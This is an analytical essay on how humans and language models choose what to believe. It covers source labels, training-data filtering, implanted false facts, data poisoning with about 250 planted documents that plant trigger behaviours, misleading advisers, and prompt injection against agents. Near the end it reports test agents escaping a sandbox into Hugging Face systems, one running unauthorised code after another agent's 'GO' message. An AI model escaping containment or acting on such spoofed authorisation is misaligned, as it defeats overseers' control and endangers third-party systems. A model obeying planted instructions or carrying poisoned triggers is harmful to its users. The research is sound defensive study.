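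Szegőfi and Heintz discuss another objection, that vigilance evolved for small groups in which liars were soon found out, and may not suit a world full of anonymous strangers. They resist the more pessimistic version of this objection because reliable newspapers and other institutions can serve as sources that readers judge much as they once judged their neighbours. Mercier's optimism therefore depends on whether such institutions exist and whether people can recognise them.

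### Why naming the publisher changed so little

Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, tested whether showing people a story's publisher helps them spot false stories, as it should if they go by the source. They showed 562 Americans 24 real headlines, half of them true, laid out as Facebook posts. Some people saw no publisher, some saw the publisher's web address in small grey type and some saw a large banner with its logo. The format did not significantly affect how well people told true headlines from false ones, or which they said they would share. A second experiment, with 1,845 people, compared the banner with the grey type and again found no significant difference.

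Participants knew which publishers to distrust, but one group's trust in each publisher correlated with how accurate its headlines seemed to another group that wasn't shown the publisher's name. The correlation was 0.73 for the original headlines, and 0.53 and 0.43 in two surveys that used 600 headlines from 60 publishers. Fake-news sites tend to publish things that sound fake, so seeing the publisher's name usually confirms what a reader has already concluded.

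This can make a label useless, as in a hypothetical set of 100 true headlines and 100 false ones. A reader finds 80 of the true headlines and 20 of the false ones plausible, so a headline she finds plausible is 80 percent likely to be true. Publishers she trusts also printed 80 of the true headlines and 20 of the false ones.

- If these are exactly the same headlines, learning the publisher tells her nothing new. A plausible headline is still 80 percent likely to be true.
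- If the two cues are independent among the true headlines and among the false ones, learning the publisher is worth a lot. A plausible headline from a trusted publisher is 94 percent likely to be true, and one from a distrusted publisher only 50 percent.

Even in the independent case, the two cues would have a correlation of 0.36 because both are related to the truth. The correlations that Dias and colleagues found are therefore only suggestive evidence of how much a careful reader could have learned from the labels.

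In a further, more direct experiment with 2,007 people and 30 headlines, naming the publisher made a difference mainly when the publisher's trustworthiness didn't match the headline's plausibility. People believed a plausible headline less if it came from a distrusted site, and an implausible one more if it came from a trusted publisher. This may also explain why the volunteers who read about valium as a cough remedy were so much more impressed by a nurse than by a drug addict. The experimenters had attributed the same claim to both, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

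Dias and colleagues then checked 120 headlines that people had found plausible although they came from distrusted sites. They found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood, and they couldn't settle the other 21. A reader who disbelieved all of them because of the label would have rejected 65 true headlines to avoid 34 that contained falsehoods. That policy is a poor one for trivia, and is worthwhile only if believing a falsehood does about twice as much harm as believing a truth does good.

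### Text with nobody behind it

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that readers of a chatbot's answer can judge almost nothing except its content, because they have no publisher to look up. When a person makes a claim, readers can ask who that person is, what they stand to gain, how often they have been right and where they heard it. According to Kubsch, a language model draws on more sources than it could list, has no interests that readers could weigh and has no reputation at stake in the particular claim. Readers can still judge the style, but developers train these systems to produce answers that people like, so the answers tend to sound confident whether or not they are right.

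Kubsch thinks readers then invent a source and judge that invented person. Someone who imagines scientists as certain and technical pictures such an expert when reading a fluent, technical answer. Someone whose community scientists have harmed may picture a person to distrust. Citations help, but a made-up reference looks like a real one. In one check Kubsch cites, 44.5 percent of the references were fabricated in research proposals that a leading model wrote without access to the literature.

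He presents this as a limit on Mercier's argument. Confidence has some value as a cue in human speakers because a confident speaker risks embarrassment if she is wrong, but training can produce confidence without that risk.

Kubsch seems right about confidence, but he goes too far in saying that the source has disappeared. A source doesn't need interests or a reputation to have a track record. People trust a thermometer because it has been accurate before, and they can rate a chatbot the same way. Kubsch cites a study in which doctors judged between 5 and 13 percent of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions to be unsafe. That is a crude judgment about sources, since it doesn't identify which answers are unsafe and a new version of the system may do better or worse. The companies behind the chatbots also have reputations and interests, although a company that loses customers over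 bad answers in general may not be hurt much by a single one.

Judging by content also helps least where people most want help. In one of Kubsch's examples, a student asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time, and the AI replies that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so some of its energy is lost. The answer sounds expert but is wrong. The ball regains on the way down the kinetic energy it lost to gravity on the way up, and it loses energy as heat and sound when it squashes against the floor. A student who knows this can reject the answer, but she had little need to ask. One who doesn't is like the learner whose check passed 40 percent of truths and 30 percent of falsehoods. Kubsch advises her to notice that she can't assess the claim, and either leave it open or take it to somebody who can check it.

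Mercier doesn't expect a flood of AI-written junk to change much. He thinks people will go on rejecting what is too implausible and, for everything else, relying mainly on newspapers and colleagues they trust. He concedes that this would fail if those intermediaries became unreliable. He and Kubsch are mostly describing different situations. A journalist who writes an article with a chatbot's help still puts her name on it and has to answer for its mistakes. Kubsch's worry applies to someone who asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, without checking with anyone else. If that person calls a pharmacist to confirm the dose, they are again relying on a source they trust.

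## Selecting what language models are trained on

Unlike a pharmacist, who learned safe doses from textbooks that somebody had checked, a chatbot learned from whatever text its developer collected. During training, a language model predicts each next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token more likely next time. The procedure does not depend on who wrote the text or whether it is true. For example, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary training handles an online biography of Apple's Tim Cook in the same way as the joke "Tim doesn't cook anymore".

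The developer therefore sets most of the acceptance policy. People choose the text and the model learns from what they keep, which is why Valiant says that current AI systems are generally not standalone learners.

### Choosing by site and choosing by page

Most large training sets start from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. A developer can select from it by source, using a list of sites to allow or block. Each decision covers every page on a site, and a few sites supply much of the text, so a developer can cover much of it by judging only those sites. In DCLM, a public training set that Gao and colleagues used, the most common 0.2 percent of domains supply about 42 percent of the documents, and the most common 2 percent supply about 65 percent. A developer who vetted that 2 percent by hand would still not have checked the sites that supply the other third.

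OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on WebText, a collection of pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted for. OpenAI's policy was source-based, since it relied on the crowd to choose pages, but the crowd presumably judged the pages by their content. A weakness of this policy is that people also vote for links because the pages are funny or infuriating.

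The simplest content-based filters are rules that delete, for example, pages that mostly repeat one line or copy another page word for word. Deleting copies matters because training adjusts a model towards a claim each time the claim appears, even if every page took it from the same source. A rule against exact copies does not remove paraphrases of the claim.

A classifier can make finer distinctions. The developer collects pages from a site he trusts, such as Wikipedia, and random pages from the web. A program then learns which words and phrases distinguish the two groups. If 30 percent of the Wikipedia pages contain the word "century" and only 5 percent of the random pages do, finding "century" on a new page multiplies the odds that it belongs with the Wikipedia group by 6. Finding "click here" might divide them by 20. The program combines these clues into a score, and the developer keeps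 the pages with the highest scores. Gao and colleagues list several teams that have selected pages for their resemblance to sites like Wikipedia, beginning with the developers of GPT-3 in 2020.

This turns a judgement about a source into a judgement about content. The developer prefers these pages because he trusts Wikipedia, but the score depends only on the words, so a page would keep its score if it moved to a stranger's blog. The score ignores the reason for trusting Wikipedia, which is that its editors correct mistakes. A blog post that makes false claims about inoculation in measured prose could score well, while a nurse's accurate but chatty forum post might not.

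A content filter also changes which sources the model learns from, as Gao and colleagues point out. For example, if a developer has 100 pages from encyclopedias and 900 from forums, and the filter keeps 90 percent of the encyclopedia pages and 10 percent of the forum pages, 90 of each remain, and the encyclopedias' share rises from a tenth to a half. A developer who simply decided to use fewer forums would end up with a similar mixture of sources, but with different forum pages.

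From about 2023, some developers replaced classifiers that relied on word clues with large language models that grade each page, for instance on how educational it is. The grades can reflect a page's argument, but grading the whole web takes a lot of computing. When Gao and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to write a two- or three-word topic for every document, it took about as much computing as training their own model with 1.6 billion parameters. They consider it unclear whether grading improves a model more than using the same computing for training.

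DCLM is a set of pages that a classifier selected from an earlier set called RefinedWeb. In 2025 comparisons by Gao and colleagues, models trained on DCLM did better on average than models trained on RefinedWeb. The researchers then applied the classifier again to a pool of 250 billion tokens from DCLM and discarded the lowest-scoring 30 percent. The average score over ten tests rose only from 55.7 to 56.0, probably because the first pass had already removed most of what the classifier could identify as bad.

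The second pass may even have discarded useful pages. Scores rose on questions from exams (36.1 to 37.2) and about popular misconceptions (35.2 to 37.8), but fell on questions about common sense (64.8 to 62.9) and social situations (54.2 to 52.4). One would expect this pattern if the discarded pages were those where people chat about their lives. But with one training run and 1,000 questions per test, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

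### Telling the model where the text came from

Filtering removes doubtful text before training starts. The alternative is to keep the text and label it with its source, in the hope that the model will learn how reliable each source is.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models on short biographies of invented people and measuring how much of the information the models stored. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. One eighth of the training text was about a limited set of people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths was junk about people drawn from a set of 100 million, which was so large that hardly anyone appeared twice.

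The junk reduced the amount that models stored about the recurring people by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful text alone. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same marker at the start of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of 2, even though nothing in the training text explained the marker. They compare adding the marker to putting Wikipedia's domain name at the top of every Wikipedia page, and conclude that models can learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge.

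In this experiment, "useful" text was text whose facts were repeated often. It was no more accurate than the junk, since all the people in the biographies were invented. The models prioritized marked text because its facts were repeated, so they might also prioritize a website that repeated the same fifty falsehoods. The amount of training also affected how much the junk reduced storage. When each fact appeared 1,000 times instead of 100, models trained with junk and no marker stored only 1.3 times less than models trained with 100 appearances and no junk.

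Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web pages. For the first 90 percent of training, they put each document's domain name in front of it. For the last 10 percent, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. This last stage was essential, because a model trained with names throughout averaged only 50.3 on the tests when the names were missing.

With the plain stage included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7, compared with 55.7 for one trained in the ordinary way on the same 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found improvements at four model sizes and with three training sets, so luck is a less likely explanation.

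They then changed what they put in front of the documents:

| Label | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Random string standing for the domain | 56.7 |
| Only the ending of the domain, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Topic written by another model | 56.6 |

Random strings worked as well as real names, so the model needed information about which documents belonged together, but not about Wikipedia's reputation. Topics worked almost as well as sources, although a topic describes the content. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or may just organise what it learns better, without distinguishing good groups from bad ones. Only the first would be a source policy, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

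Labels also affected the finished model's answers. On a test of common sense, without any worked examples, it scored 54.7 percent with no label, 60.9 percent with the name of the trivia site Fact Monster in front of the question, and 53.6 percent with the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model had clearly learned that different sites go with different kinds of text, but predicting what a site would say doesn't require believing it.

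Labels can also make models worse at inferring what kind of text they are reading from a short prompt. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, a later paper, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from artificial grammars, so they knew which hidden rules had produced each passage. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those rules from a short prompt than models trained without them, but about equally good with a long prompt. Presumably, a model that always gets a label has less practice at identifying text from a few words. Labels are therefore more of a trade-off than the scores on web pages suggest, at least for users who ask short questions.

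### Learning which tag to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) included a source that was wrong, unlike the labelling experiments on facts and web pages. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases (for example, that "xyz" is Cleopatra) and on questions and answers about the aliases (for example, that xyz was a queen).

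Each definition began with one of two random strings, tag A or tag B. Definitions with tag A always matched the answers, while those with tag B never did. For example, a definition with tag B might identify somebody as Socrates when, according to the answers, that person had lived in Britain.

In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with tag A and some with tag B. This time all the definitions were correct, and there were no questions and answers to check them against. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new aliases, and it answered better about those defined with tag A. This result parallels the experiment with the two teachers and the squeegee, with random strings in place of the teachers. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases each time. In the Pythia models they used, the effect first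 became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

They also varied how reliable the tags were in the first stage. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. When tag A was right 95 percent of the time and tag B was wrong 95 percent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on the fit. A wrong definition tagged A influenced it more than a correct one tagged B, even though the training text included answers that contradicted the wrong definition. Three-year-olds treated their own teacher in much the same way.

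One result doesn't fit this account. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included a third tag in the second stage, which the model had not seen before. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on definitions with tag A, even though tag A had always marked correct definitions. They have no explanation for this effect, which disappeared when they trained the model on all the text at once.

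They are also unsure how the preference for A over B arises. The direction of the adjustments during training may partly explain it. After the first stage, an adjustment that makes one of A's definitions more likely also tends to make the matching answers more likely. This effect is weaker for B's definitions. The model could therefore learn more from A without storing any assessment of A for later use.

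However it works, the model develops this preference for a tag because the tagged text agrees with the rest of the training text. The model can't observe Cleopatra, for example, so it updates on expectations rather than outcomes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to trust a popular conspiracy theory in the same way, because many other pages seem to support it.

A more realistic test found little sign of such a preference. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, trained models on documents that supported a false claim. One version of the documents named well-known people and institutions, another named invented ones, and a third named none. The models took up the claim equally well from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also changed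 much else about the documents besides their apparent authority. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a source-based policy, because each model saw only one version and so could not compare a good source with a bad one.

### Whether implausible claims meet resistance

A model could still have a content policy without a source policy, though the mathematics of training seems to make this unlikely. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the standard training rule pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. A token given a probability of 90 percent gets a push of 0.1, and one given 1 percent gets a push of 0.99. The text that the model rated least likely therefore changes it most, whereas a listener who accepts only credible claims would ignore the claims they found least likely.

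Slocum and colleagues found that plausibility matters all the same. They tried to make a model with 70 billion parameters believe 24 false claims, one at a time, in four groups:

| Group | Example of a false claim |
| --- | --- |
| Events after the model's training text ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
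| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Blatant errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained the target model further on the mixture.

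To find out whether the model believed the claim or merely repeated it, they tested whether it used the claim when nobody had mentioned it. For example, a model trained to think that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write the software for a smart oven, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

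Most of the false claims survived. Models applied them in tasks where they were only indirectly relevant, defended them in debate, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Giving a different model more time to reason made hardly any difference. In one case, it recalled and considered the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but still settled on 450°F. Across several model families, larger models believed the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones did.

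The blatant errors were implanted much less firmly. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistake in a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Slocum and colleagues also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that separated most of the implanted claims from true ones, but it missed all the recent events and three of the five earlier events it was tested on.

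How well training instilled a claim depended largely on how probable the claim was to the model beforehand. The probability that the model gave to the false answer on a multiple-choice test before training accounted for about 60 percent of the variation on most measures. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well. These figures are rough because there were only 24 claims, but they suggest that prior plausibility affects models and people similarly.

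It hinders belief in a false claim but doesn't prevent it. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for blatant errors it kept growing up to 40,000. A sensible listener may also come to believe an unlikely claim after enough reports, but only if the witnesses are independent, and these documents all came from one writer working from one description of an imaginary world. Making the documents more varied, without adding any, even led the model to apply the claim more widely. A model trained this way seems to have no defence against a single source that repeats a claim in many different documents.

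However, this was additional training, in which documents about one claim made up half the text. A similar number of documents spread through a model's original training would be mixed with far more other text, so the figures don't show how many false pages on the open web would produce the same belief.

### A few hundred planted documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents, mixed into ordinary training text, could teach a language model to misbehave in one narrow circumstance and behave normally otherwise. That number was enough for every model they trained from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Further training on clean text weakened a planted behaviour somewhat. The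 largest of these models is small by the standards of 2026, and it is not yet known whether the pattern holds for much larger ones.

For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016 percent of the training text. Kearns and Li's adversary needed about one example in eleven to keep a learner from reaching 90 percent accuracy. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. Kearns and Li counted mistakes over all the cases a learner meets. If the trigger for the planted behaviour appears in one conversation in a billion, a model that misbehaves every time it appears has an error rate only a billionth higher, and an ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss the behaviour.

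Developers usually describe filters by the percentage of bad pages they stop. This is the wrong measure for planted text, because the harm depends on the number of pages that get through. A filter that stops 99.9 percent of bad pages still lets through a thousand out of a million. The growth of training sets doesn't help, since the clean text doesn't dilute the planted text as one would expect.

A list of allowed sites protects the model only as well as those sites control who can write on them, and many reputable sites publish comments, reviews or edits by strangers. Its one advantage is that if a site proves to be compromised, a developer who recorded where each document came from can remove everything from that site and retrain. A quality classifier should catch planted text that is visibly strange, but it is much less likely to catch text that reads like the pages it was trained to score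 highly, because it scores how a page is written and not how training on the page will affect a model.

The model's own tendencies are unlikely to make up for this. In the experiment with the tags, the model learned to discount a source only after that source had been wrong about a large number of aliases, and a few hundred documents from scattered sites don't provide a comparable record of errors for any one source. A tendency to discount implausible claims may not help either, because a document can teach a model a behaviour without making any claim that conflicts with what the model has already learned.

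## What language models and AI agents accept from what they read

Developers can try to filter planted text out of training data, but most of what a model reads after training gets no such check. An *agent* is a language model that can take actions such as searching the web and spending money. When a user asks an agent to book a hotel, it reads pages that neither the user nor the developer has seen.

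Valiant wrote in December 2024 that AI systems were generally not standalone. He added that a standalone machine would need carefully crafted policies for belief choice, and that any failure of those policies could leave it coping badly with a complex world. Whether an agent that uses the web is already standalone depends on what has to change for it to count as having learned.

### Answers, notes and weights

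Suppose an agent reads on a travel site that the Grand Hotel has closed. The claim can have three kinds of effect:

- It can change one answer. The page becomes part of the model's *context*, the text from which it works out what to write next, and the agent books another hotel. The effect ends with the session.
- It can change the agent's stored memory. The agent writes "the Grand has closed" in a file of notes and reads the file again in later sessions. The effect lasts until somebody corrects the note.
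- It can change the model's weights, which is another name for its parameters. This normally happens only if a developer trains a model on the page or on a record of the session. Every user of that model may then get the same answer.

Valiant's statement still describes a model's weights fairly well, since developers normally decide when to train and on what. It was already doubtful for single answers when he made it, because ChatGPT and Gemini were drawing on web searches, as Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had noted in *ClashEval*. Valiant himself says that a system needs a policy for belief choice once outside information can change its behaviour, and booking a different hotel is such a change. A search engine ranked the page and the developer may have blocked some other sites, but neither checked whether the Grand had closed. The agent is in the same position as the child using a phone on the bus,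 even though its training was more like a classroom.

Agents need more caution when saving notes than when giving a single answer. Schlichtkrull (2025) warns in *Attacks by Content* that attackers may plant a memory in an agent to steer what it does later, much as advertisers do with people. An agent can also lose track of a note's source. If it reads a rival hotel's claim that the Grand has closed and saves only the claim, it will later find the claim in its own file with no sign of where it came from. A programmer can prevent this by making the agent save the web address and date with every note.

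### When a document contradicts the model

In 2024 Google's AI summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved a mistaken or satirical page. The model's training data must have included plenty of ordinary pizza recipes, so the retrieved page apparently influenced the answer more than they did.

Wu, Wu and Zou measured how often this happens. They asked six models over 1,200 questions about topics such as drug doses, sports records and place names, first without a document and then with one that contained either the right answer or an altered one. Some alterations were slight and others absurd. The table shows how often each model followed the document when either the model's original answer or the document's answer was right, but not both.

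| Model | Followed a wrong document | Followed a right document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

The models were less likely to follow a document the further it departed from their own answer. For example, without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of one drug as 20 mg, when the correct dose was 30 mg. It accepted 30 from a document, and also 45, but went back to 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. Models were also less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10 percentage points of extra probability a model gave its own answer, its likelihood of preferring the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Both kinds of resistance are reasonable under the Bayesian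 model, though not necessarily in these amounts.

GPT-4o had good reason to defer to documents, even though it followed wrong ones 61 percent of the time. It answered only 47 percent of the questions correctly on its own, and 94 percent with a correct document. When it knew the right answer but was given a wrong document, it kept its answer about a third of the time, so it got roughly 15 percent of all questions right with wrong documents. If other wrong documents mislead it about as often, reading is better than relying on memory whenever more than about 40 percent of documents are right. Most reference works are well above that level. However, the model treats the occasional bad page much like the good ones, so the policy fails there.

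The models may also have deferred partly because the standard prompt told them to use the retrieved text. When the researchers invited GPT-4 to use its own judgement, it followed the documents less, especially where it was confident. They also compared GPT-4o's confidence in its answers with and without the document, each relative to its usual level, and kept the more confident answer. On questions where either the model or the document was right, this raised accuracy from 62 to 75 percent, but the method also rejected correct documents more often.

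However, confidence is an imperfect guide. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy reflected the credibility of the source it was reading, but that the probabilities it assigned to its words did not.

### Which document to believe

An agent that searches the web usually finds several pages, which may contradict one another. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real pages that give conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 one paragraph supporting yes and one supporting no, and counted how often the models' answers agreed with each paragraph.

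Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references to a paragraph or giving it a more objective tone made it no more convincing than adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, and sometimes less. But a paragraph convinced models substantially more often if it began by stating that it was about the question. The researchers conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore signs of credibility that matter to people.

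The second half of that conclusion may be unfair, because ignoring the references was arguably sensible. Another model had inserted them, and the models under test could not look them up. The effect of the opening announcement is harder to defend, because the announcement adds no evidence. The experiment was about style. The models saw no web address or date and were told to use only the text provided.

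In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether language models prefer some kinds of sources to others. They gave models two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a birth date. Because the subject was invented, the models could not use facts learned in training to choose between the tables. The researchers first recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer without sources, and then attributed the tables to invented governments, newspapers, social media accounts or private individuals. If the probability of one answer rose from 50 to 65 percent when its table was attributed to a newspaper and the other table to a private individual, the model's preference for the newspaper would be 15 percentage points.

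All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred governments and newspapers to both kinds of individual, and governments came first in the combined ranking. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title mattered little. These were openly downloadable models from 2024 and 2025 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models of 2026. It does show that models can follow a source policy without being asked.

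Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. This is a weakness in the policy, because repetition adds no independent evidence and should count for little. Extra training reduced the effect by up to 79 percent while keeping at least 72 percent of the original preferences.

Asking a model whom it trusts doesn't reliably reveal its policy. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preferences matched the direction of their choices but were significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preferences opposed their choices. Wan and colleagues found little relation between the paragraphs that models rated as convincing and the ones whose answers they adopted. Most of Schuster's models usually didn't say that a question couldn't be answered when they had that option, even though the two tables gave them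 no way to answer it.

A model that prefers government sources isn't necessarily accurate, and *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) cautions against reading sensitivity to such cues as a measure of factual correctness. A registry office is probably the best source for a birth date, but a ministry may be a poor source on its own failures. Having a model explicitly judge its sources may not improve its accuracy much either. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), the model gpt-oss-20b first rated how trustworthy its documents were, and its score on a test of popular misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

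### Speakers with something to gain

A source can know the truth and still have a reason to hide it. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take this into account. In their first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a blurred picture, then saw another player's estimate. The models moved their own estimates further towards the other player's when they had secretly observed it than when the player had offered it as advice. They also moved them further when the two players shared the reward than when they competed for it. People show both tendencies.

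The second experiment used short, controlled stories, or vignettes, about finance, property and medicine. In each setting the speaker was a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover who would receive between nothing and $1,000 for making a recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models with people and with a mathematical account of how a rational listener should respond. In that account, a speaker cares about a mixture of the listener's reward L and their own reward S:

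λL + (1 − λ)S,

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one.

Suppose a bad investment fund would lose the listener 10 points and earn the speaker a commission of 6. Selling the bad fund is worth −8.4 to a lover with λ = 0.9, so the lover will tend not to recommend it, and a recommendation from the lover is good evidence that the fund is sound. Selling it is worth 2.8 to a stranger with λ = 0.2. The stranger's recommendation is weak evidence because the stranger has reason to recommend the fund whether it is good or bad. Without the commission, the stranger's figure falls to −2, and the same recommendation becomes stronger evidence.

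Ordinary models' judgements correlated above 0.9 with people's and above 0.78 with the rational account. Models that reason at length before answering did worse, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.87 with people's judgements and 0.32 to 0.72 with the rational account. In the third experiment, models read 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos and judged the products. Their correlation with the rational account dropped below 0.2, but prompting them to consider intentions and incentives improved it substantially.

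A vignette states the relationship and the fee, while in a real advertisement the reader has to pick both out from talk about the product. Wu and colleagues found that this extra material distracted the models. But the comparison probably exaggerates the decline. All 300 speakers were sponsored, so their motives may have differed less than those of an unpaid lover and a stranger with $1,000 at stake, and a smaller range of motives tends to lower the correlation.

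A high correlation also doesn't rule out excessive trust, because a model could rank every speaker correctly and still believe all of them far too much. The first experiment showed a sign of this. When the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60 percent of the way towards the other player's number in three of the four conditions, compared with about 35 percent for people.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how much a model relies on a particular source. If that source estimates a figure at a, the other sources' estimates average c, and the model answers y, the model's reliance on the source is (y − c)/(a − c). For example, if a salesman's estimate is 200, every other source's is 100, and the model answers 150, its reliance on the salesman is 0.5.

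### Advice a model can see through

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) studied models' actions rather than their judgements. They tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in simulated tasks based on real material. The agent had to find a safe game download among sites carrying malware, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, which knew the right answer, gave the agent either helpful or malicious advice.

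Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71 percent of the time. Helpful advice raised that to 91 percent, and malicious advice cut it to about 31 percent. Yet when asked, the agents could usually tell helpful advice from malicious advice. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions recommended by malicious advisers at −0.47 on average and those recommended by helpful advisers at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents are naively trusting, perhaps because their training rewarded them for pleasing users. A simpler description is that the agents could judge the advice but didn't do so unless prompted, which would also explain why mentioning motives helped with the YouTube advertisements.

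The first remedy tested was a warning in the prompt that advice might be manipulative. The second was a *harness*, a program around the model that queries it three separate times. The first query identifies the action the adviser wants. The second estimates the value v of that action without showing the model the adviser's words, so that eloquence can't affect the estimate. The third asks what the model would do with no advice. The harness then adjusts its rating of the adviser and follows the advice only if that rating exceeds the model's own expected success rate.

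Adding the average changes that Robinson and colleagues report to the starting figures gives these success rates:

| Policy | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |
| No adviser at all | 71% | 71% |

The harness protects agents well, but mostly by making them ignore advice. Agents using it lose 17 of the 20 points that a helpful adviser adds, because one good recommendation barely raises the adviser's rating. The rating starts at 0.5, and a recommendation with a positive value v raises it to 0.5 + v²/4. A typical helpful recommendation, with v = 0.54, produces a rating of only 0.57. If the model expects to succeed 70 percent of the time alone, v must exceed 0.89 before the harness will overrule it. In the shopping and coding tasks, the agent makes a single choice, so the adviser cannot build a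 better record.

On these figures, an agent that listens to everybody does better than one with the harness when fewer than about a third of its advisers are malicious. This comparison counts all failures equally, though a virus can do far more harm than a missed bargain. The percentages are also rough, since there were only 4 download tasks and 10 of each other kind.

The harness receives no information about how the advice turned out, so it updates the adviser's rating based on expectations, like the readers of the articles about the bypass. If the model evaluates harmful advice as sensible, the adviser's rating goes up.

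### Whose instructions count

Text on a web page can contain instructions as well as claims. Developers commonly handle the instructions with a source policy that ranks them by origin. The developer's instructions come first, the user's apply within the limits the developer sets, and those in text the agent retrieves carry no authority. Suppose a developer instructs a shop's AI assistant not to refund more than £50. The assistant should refuse a customer's request for £80, and if a product review contains an instruction to refund everyone, the assistant should treat it as part of the review and not follow it.

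Schlichtkrull gives two examples that show where this policy stops helping. One website offers an airline ticket for £100 and tells agents to ignore its competitors, even if they are cheaper. Another offers the ticket for £100 and promises to refund 90 percent after three days. The agent can disregard the first site's order because of where it came from, but the second site is only making a claim. If the claim is true, the ticket costs £10 and the agent should probably buy it. Against a rival ticket at £80, the offer is better value on average only if the chance of getting the refund is above about 22 percent, and the agent can't estimate that chance by ranking instructions.

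Applying the same ranking to facts would make matters worse, because a model that deferred to its user on facts as well as instructions would agree with the user's mistakes.

An agent that ranks instructions by source also has to identify the source correctly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Citing OpenAI's report, Robinson and colleagues write that one agent had noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on an improvised message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code. Under the ranking, another agent's message should have had no more authority than a web page, but the agent accepted a false claim about what the message was.

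### Checking facts before acting

Schlichtkrull uses the term *attack by content* for false or misleading information that subverts an agent. Most such content is scams, propaganda and slanted advertising written for people, but some now targets machines. Sellers on online marketplaces have posted fake listings that warn human readers not to buy, counting on bots to miss the warning.

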